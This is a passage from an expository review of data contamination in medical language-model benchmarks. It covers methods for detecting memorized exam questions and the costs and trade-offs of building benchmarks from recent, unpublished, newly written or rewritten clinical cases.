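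With 50 cases in each group, the same difference would have an interval from about −4 to 24 points and could be due to chance. Testers would need nearly 900 cases in each group to distinguish a smaller drop, such as 90% to 87%, from zero. A score on a small benchmark can therefore be several points too high even when there is no significant drop.

Even a clear drop on later cases doesn't prove memorization, because those cases may be harder. Journal editors may come to prefer longer or stranger cases, and question writers may write for a different exam. A later case may also depend on a disease definition or a test that didn't exist before the cutoff. Later cases can also be easier, which would hide the effect of memorization. This may happen in the NEJM Image Challenge, where newer cases come with more text.

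An older model can help measure the difference in difficulty. Suppose its training ended before any of the 400 cases appeared, and it scores 85% on the first 200 and 80% on the second 200. It can't have memorized any of them, so its 5-point drop must come from the cases themselves or from chance. Subtracting this from the newer model's 10-point drop leaves 5 points that memorization might explain.

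That remainder is even less certain than the original difference. If the two models' errors were unrelated, its interval would run from about −5 to 15 points. The real interval is probably somewhat narrower, because models tend to fail on the same cases. The method also assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally, which is doubtful if one is much stronger.

Dates can also mislead. A question bank may repost an old question under a new date, and a case may circulate at a conference before a journal prints it, so it is best to leave out cases from the months around the cutoff.

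#### The MedBullets comparison

MedBullets looks like a good place to try this, because it is one of the three websites where Jin and colleagues got MedQA's American questions. A newer collection has 308 questions that the site has posted since April 2022, about two years after MedQA came out. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on 303 of them, and every model scored lower than on MedQA, by 5.5 to 16.2 points.

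Much of the drop in scores from MedQA to the newer questions could be due to the stage of the exam rather than to models having memorized MedQA. The newer questions follow the style of Steps 2 and 3 of the licensing exam, whereas MedQA also includes many questions from Step 1. The word-counting program that Jia and colleagues built, which has no memory of exam questions in the usual sense, scored about seven points lower on MedQA's later-step questions than on those from Step 1.

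All fourteen models could also have trained on at least part of MedBullets, since the oldest model came out in July 2024, more than two years after the first MedBullets questions. The reconstruction results don't suggest that the models had memorized MedQA much better than MedBullets. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 30.3% of the MedQA questions and 29.4% of the MedBullets questions.

Harder questions also explain the pattern across models at least as well as memorization does. In the six pairs of models from the same company, the smaller models lost an average of 12.3 points and the larger ones 7.7. If the gap came mainly from memorizing MedQA, we would expect the larger models to lose more, since they usually memorize more.

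A fairer test would compare the new questions with only the later-step questions in MedQA and include a control model whose training ended before April 2022. If that model shows the same drop, a difference between the two sets of questions caused it.

#### Writing new cases for the comparison

Testers can also write new questions. *MedAgent-R1* reports 73.0% on 100 questions that physicians wrote after the team collected its data, close to the model's average of 75.12% on existing benchmarks. The paper concludes from this that memorization did not inflate the model's scores.

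The evidence doesn't support such a firm conclusion. With 100 questions, the margin of error is almost 9 points, so memory could have raised the benchmark scores by several points without this test detecting it. The new questions also covered guideline updates from 2025, while the 75.12% is an average over benchmarks with quite different content. If the new questions were easier, the two scores could be similar even if memory had raised the benchmark average.

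### Which tests to use, and in what order

All these tests can raise false alarms and miss real exposure, but for different reasons:

| Test | Access needed | Common false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data | Stock phrases and very short questions | Paraphrases, and any data not searched |
| Search by meaning | The training data | Different patients with similar findings | Reworded cases below the chosen similarity |
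| Published order | Token probabilities | Questions grouped by topic or image | Cases that the model read separately or in another order |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and similar unseen texts | Comparison texts that differ in style or difficulty | Weak traces in a small benchmark |
| Completion | Text output | Predictable endings | A remembered diagnosis without the wording |
| Picking the original wording | Text output | Unnatural paraphrases | Cases that the model knows only in another form |
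| Rebuilding from options | Text output and a judge | Distinctive options | Vignettes remembered without their options |
| Before and after the cutoff | Scores and dates | Harder later cases | Small effects, or effects hidden by easier later cases |

If the training data are available, an overlap search should come first, because it is the only test that finds the text itself. It makes sense to start by matching short pieces of text, which catches edited copies, and to have someone read the matches. A search by meaning can then check the remaining questions for paraphrases.

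Testers who don't have access to the training data can start by sorting the cases by date, which takes little work. If there are a few hundred cases on each side of the model's training cutoff, they can compare the scores and run an older model as a control. The score on the later cases is useful whatever the comparison shows, because the model can't have memorized those cases.

A completion test is a sensible next step because it works with any model and a long exact match is hard to dispute. It should include new cases in the same style to show how much a model can guess. For an open model, the order test is worth adding if the testers also run it on a model that can't have seen the benchmark.

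Reconstruction from options should come last because it works only for multiple-choice questions and can't distinguish memory from a good guess without newly written questions as a baseline. It can still flag questions for closer review, such as those that several models reconstruct even though the options have little in common.

Testers who find exposed questions should report accuracy with and without them, and say how many they removed. Removing the 12 flagged questions changed Med-PaLM 2's MedQA score by about 0.1 points. If the search had flagged 300 questions, removing them could have changed the score much more, but the remaining questions might also have been harder or easier than the full set. Testers should therefore run the older control model on the same reduced test, to show how much of any change comes from this difference in difficulty.

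## Building benchmarks from cases a model cannot have seen

Tests for exposure often leave doubt about whether a model has seen a case. A benchmark builder can avoid much of that doubt by choosing cases that weren't public when the developers trained the model. The main options are to collect cases newer than the training cutoff, use unpublished cases, write new cases, or rewrite old ones.

Keeping the test file secret does not stop every kind of contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies contamination by which precautions fail to prevent it. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data, but if the builder wrote them from published case reports, a model may have been trained on those reports. A new question can also follow a familiar template, and a model with web access can look up the answer during the test.

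### LiveMedBench: new questions from online medical communities

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from four websites where verified doctors discuss patients or answer their questions. iCliniq and the Student Doctor Network are in English, and DXY and Medlive are in Chinese. The benchmark has 2,756 text-only cases, all posted since January 2023.

Language models turn each discussion into a case in three steps:

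1. A small model extracts the patient's history, the main question and the doctor's advice. It drops discussions that lack any of these.
2. A larger model checks that the history contains enough information to answer the question. It also compares the advice with medical guidelines and articles, and rejects the case if they contradict any of it.
3. The small model checks that every detail appears in the original discussion, then writes up the case.

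The model being tested answers in free text. Another program turns the doctor's advice into about six scoring criteria per case, each with a weight from −10 to 10, and GPT-4.1 decides which ones the answer meets. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a case gives 10 points for naming norovirus, 5 for advising fluids and −10 for suggesting antibiotics. An answer that names only norovirus scores 10/15, or 67%. If it also suggests antibiotics, it scores zero.

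GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models, at 39.2%. Thirty-two of the models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff than on the full set, by up to 3.99 points. This comparison understates the difference between old and new cases, because the full set includes the new ones. If 40% of the cases came after a model's cutoff, a 4-point fall from the full set would mean a 6.7-point gap between earlier and later cases.

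Memorization is only one possible cause of the lower scores on recent cases. The models answered many of the same recent cases, so nearly all of their scores would fall together if those cases were slightly harder. Missing knowledge may also matter. GLM-4.5 scored 22.5% unaided on the full set and 16.2% unaided on cases from January 2026, but 20.5% on the January cases when it could consult retrieved medical texts. Yan and colleagues didn't report whether the texts would have helped as much on older cases.

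The low scores seem to come mostly from the task and the scoring, not from how recent the cases are, since GPT-5.2 scored 36.8% on the January 2026 cases, only 2.4 points below its overall score. An answer earns marks only for points that one doctor chose to make, even if its other advice is sound. The automatic scores also agreed only moderately with those of two physicians, with a correlation of 0.54 on 50 cases.

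For a diagnostic benchmark, the larger problem is the answer key, which rests on a doctor's advice in an online discussion. LiveMedBench doesn't require a test result or later report that confirms the disease. The two physicians found the advice acceptable in about 98% of the sampled cases, but they could judge only whether it was reasonable, not whether the patient had the disease. LiveMedBench therefore tests medical advice better than it tests diagnosis.

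### LiveClin: recent case reports

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built *LiveClin* from case reports that appeared in PubMed Central in the first half of 2025. They sampled reports from 72 groups of diseases and had OpenAI's o3 turn each report into three to six multiple-choice questions. The questions follow the patient from the first assessment to treatment and follow-up, and each has ten options. Other copies of o3 criticised the drafts and rejected faulty ones, and 239 physicians then checked the rest. The benchmark has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions.

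The physicians compared every question with the source report and checked that a test-taker could work out the answer from the information given. This check is stronger than LiveMedBench's, because a case report usually describes the tests behind the diagnosis and what happened to the patient. But if the treating team got the diagnosis wrong, the answer key will be wrong too.

The best model, o3, got 35.7% of cases right. A case counts as right only if the model answers all its questions correctly, and the average case has 4.69 questions. If errors were independent, a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would get about 35% of the cases right. A model can also diagnose the patient correctly but fail the case by choosing the wrong drug.

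Physicians also found the cases hard. On a sample of 100 cases, the most senior physicians beat every model, but less senior ones scored slightly below o3 and GPT-5. Physicians have no training cutoff, so their scores suggest that the task is hard regardless of how recent the cases are.

Writing the questions may have helped o3 come first. It also removed questions that it classified as unsolvable, which could favour models that reason similarly. A builder should exclude the model that wrote the questions from the ranking, or at least mark it.

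To measure how a case's age affects scores, Wang and colleagues made five pilot sets of 200 cases each, one for each half-year from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on later ones. That is a larger fall than in LiveMedBench, but the 95% confidence interval for a 10-point difference between two sets of this size runs from about 0 to 20 points. The comparison also exaggerates the fall because it uses the best earlier result. Physicians hadn't checked the pilot questions.

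The LiveClin team plans to replace all the cases every January and July, at an estimated cost of $53,500 and 11 days' work each time. The cases need replacing because later models may have trained on them, which is also true of SDBench's recent cases. LiveClin's first set is public, and a model with a training cutoff in 2026 could have seen both the questions and the reports behind them.

Between renewals, the team tests the models each month on a private set of 140 new cases to look for sudden gains. They report stable scores, but the figures are oddly uniform. All nine models scored 1.3 or 1.4 points above their main result in July 2025 and 1.2 to 1.4 points below it in August. With only 140 cases, chance should have produced larger and more varied changes.

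### Cases that nobody has published

An unpublished case can stay useful for much longer, because its protection doesn't depend on a date. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, used real-patient cases from an older study of diagnostic computer programs. The cases' owners had kept them unpublished so that others could use them in later tests. Four physicians chose six of the 105 cases, avoiding very simple cases and extremely rare diseases.

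They also replaced phrases that point straight to a disease. "Livedo reticularis", for example, became a "purple, red, lacy rash". This makes the test-taker interpret the finding instead of matching a technical term to a diagnosis.

Fifty physicians worked on the cases for an hour, half with access to GPT-4. Graders scored their answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, which is good evidence that it could do well on cases it hadn't memorized. But six cases are too few to show much about how it would do across medicine.

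Keeping cases secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Goh and colleagues print one example, so readers can't tell whether the other cases have wrong answer keys, a second defensible diagnosis or wording that favours a model. Saab and colleagues could find the faults in MedQA because they had access to every question.

A builder can reduce this problem by letting independent doctors inspect the file under a confidentiality agreement. The builder can also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. When the cases become public, outsiders can use the checksum to confirm that the cases are unchanged.

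Testing a closed model creates another risk because the builder has to send the vignettes to the company's servers. The builder therefore needs an agreement that the company won't keep the vignettes or train on them, and should never send the answer keys.

### Newly written cases

Writing new cases avoids the need for unpublished patient records, but hiring experts to write them is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, at more than $120,000, or about $270 per question.

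Medical questions can cost less if the author starts from an existing report. In a LiveClin experiment, physicians spent 189 hours writing question sets for 100 case reports, at a cost of $4,534 ($24 an hour). The o3 process cost $244 for the same number, not counting the physicians' final review. Three older models all answered 38.5% of the physicians' questions correctly, compared with 5.5% of o3's. The o3 questions were harder partly because the process sent easy drafts back for revision, a step the physicians seem not to have had.

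A model asked to invent patient cases may repeat what it has read most often. For myasthenia gravis, it will probably describe an eyelid that droops further when the patient looks up, because textbooks and exams do. The case would be new, but a model being tested could still recognise the pattern without weighing the findings. Some models, such as Meerkat, have also been trained on many machine-written cases.

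Doctors can fall into the same habit when they start from a disease and invent a patient. It is better to start from a real patient, keep some of the findings that don't fit, and have a different doctor diagnose the case without seeing the answer. The word-counting program that Jia and colleagues built can serve as another check. If it solves many more new cases than real ones, the new cases are probably too close to the textbook.

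### Rewriting old cases

Rewriting existing cases takes the least work, but changing only the words gives little protection. In the case of the man with pain on urinating, suppose a builder changes Cancun to Ibiza and "unprotected sex" to "sex without a condom". The vignette still describes a man with a recent sexual exposure, white cells in his urine and a negative culture, so a model that has memorized the original can still connect these findings with chlamydia.

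Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of updating benchmark questions. They took ten models that showed no sign of having seen any of five benchmarks, then trained them on the benchmark questions. They scored each method on fidelity and resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the old and updated versions before this training. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the model's result stays the same after it trains on the old versions.

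These are the averages for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after the milder form of training:

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% |
| Extra wrong options | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| Shuffled options | 81.4% | 89.1% |
| Six kinds of rewording and option changes combined | 68.6% | 90.1% |
| New questions in a similar style | 69.6% | 91.2% |
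| New questions that require analysis of the same topic | 66.6% | 97.0% |

Substituting synonyms and adding answer options protected the test little better than leaving it unchanged. Questions that required a new analysis protected it much better, but they no longer measured quite the same thing. None of the five benchmarks is specifically medical, but the reason rewording fails should also apply to clinical vignettes.

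Heavy rewording can also change a question's correct answer. In one example, it turned a question about the voting age into one about the voting age in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In a vignette, a small change to the length of an illness could do the same.

Zuo and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with the published explanations to see whether rewording MedXpertQA's questions and adding options had reduced leakage. ROUGE-L similarity fell only from 0.189 to 0.166. Both values are low, so there was little sign of copied explanations even before the rewrite. The check can't show whether GPT-4o remembered the diagnoses, and neither new distractors nor shuffled options help against a model that does.

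Changing the findings so that the answer changes is a better defence. In the anaemia case from MediQ, the pregnant woman has small red cells and a high red-cell count, which point to thalassaemia trait. If the builder lowers the count from 5.5 to 4 million per cubic millimetre and adds a low ferritin, the best answer becomes iron deficiency. A model that still answers thalassaemia trait may have memorised the original case.

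The other results have to change as well. With an average cell volume of 65 cubic micrometres, 5.5 million red cells per microlitre fill about 36% of the blood (the haematocrit), but 4 million fill only 26%. If the builder forgets to lower the haematocrit and the haemoglobin, the results in the vignette will be inconsistent. A doctor therefore has to check every altered case as carefully as a new one.

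### What each approach costs

| Approach | Main cost | How long the protection lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases newer than the cutoff | About $38 per case for each LiveClin renewal | Until models with later cutoffs appear | New cases may be harder or easier than old ones |
| Unpublished cases | Access to records, and doctors' time to prepare them | As long as the file stays private | Outsiders can't check the cases |
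| Newly written cases | $45 per case report for LiveClin's physicians, about $270 per question for GPQA | Until the cases become public | Textbook patterns |
| Rewritten cases | Little for rewording, more for doctors to check new answers | Little protection from rewording alone | The model may remember the diagnosis |

Recent case reports seem the best main source for most benchmark builders. Outsiders can inspect them, and their dates show which models could have trained on them. A smaller set of unpublished cases from ordinary patients would be a useful addition, because journals favour unusual cases.

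### Supporting measures

Keeping the answer keys private stops developers from training on them, but it gives less protection when a vignette comes from a published report, because the report includes the diagnosis.

A marker string is a long random code that the builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers can search their training data for the code and exclude any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. Marker strings don't work if a developer ignores them or if someone copies the vignettes into another dataset without the code. They also don't help developers exclude the original case reports, which lack the code.

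Builders also need to block web search during the test. Angulo and colleagues don't count an instruction not to search as a safeguard, because it works only if the model follows it. A model rarely needs tools to diagnose a written case, so the simplest solution is to give it none. Tests that allow searching should have a separate score.

Finally, the builder should log each model's version and cutoff, and the date each case first became public in any form, including as a preprint or conference abstract. Outsiders usually can't verify a company's reported cutoff, so Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" on their disclosure form.

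### A 300-case benchmark, renewed twice a year

A team that wants 300 new diagnosis cases every six months, or 50 a month, can't get them from a single teaching series. *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* used 22 Massachusetts General Hospital cases that appeared from January to July 2024, after an open model's pretraining had ended. At about three cases a month, the series would take eight years to produce 300.

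There are enough open-access case reports. LiveClin lost about 15% of its sampled reports during drafting and checking, so the team should start with about 355 reports. LiveClin's physicians spent an average of 57 minutes on each case they reviewed. At that pace, reviewing all 355 would take about 340 hours and cost roughly $8,000 at LiveClin's rate of $24 an hour, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. The review might go faster because each case would have only one question.

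The January 2027 edition would contain cases that first became public from July to December 2026. The July 2027 edition would replace them with cases from January to June 2027. The number of cases a model can't have seen is 50 for each month between its cutoff and the end of the period, up to 300:

| Training cutoff | Unseen cases, January 2027 edition | Unseen cases, July 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|
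| August 2025 (the date Yan and colleagues list for GPT-5.2) | 300 | 300 |
| End of August 2026 | 200 | 300 |
| End of October 2026 | 100 | 300 |
| End of February 2027 | 0 | 200 |

If the team also leaves out the month after the cutoff, in case the date is slightly wrong, each count below 300 would fall by another 50, except the one that is already zero. If a company doesn't disclose a cutoff, the team can use the model's release date, as Yan and colleagues did. This is safer but may exclude some usable cases.

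To compare models with different cutoffs, the team should use only cases that are new to all of them. For models with cutoffs in August and October 2026, these are the 100 cases from November and December. Comparing one model's score on 200 cases with the other's score on 100 would be unfair, because the September and October cases might be easier or harder than the later ones.

A hundred cases is a small test, even when both models answer the same ones. Suppose one model alone is right on 15 cases, the other alone is right on 7, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 78. The first model leads by 8 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 17. All 300 cases in the July edition would be new to both models. If the same pattern held there, the interval would narrow to about 3 to 13 points, so it may be worth waiting for that edition before declaring a winner.

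Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, so the team can run a few older models on every edition. Open models are preferable because a company may change or withdraw a closed one. Suppose an older model scores 70% in January. In July, a new model scores 68% on its 200 unseen cases, and the older model scores 64% on the same 200. The new model is 4 points ahead on the cases they share, even though its score is lower than the older model's January result.

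When the team retires an edition, it can publish the vignettes, answer keys and date log. Other doctors can then look for mistakes, and the team can correct the old scores without exposing the cases in current use.
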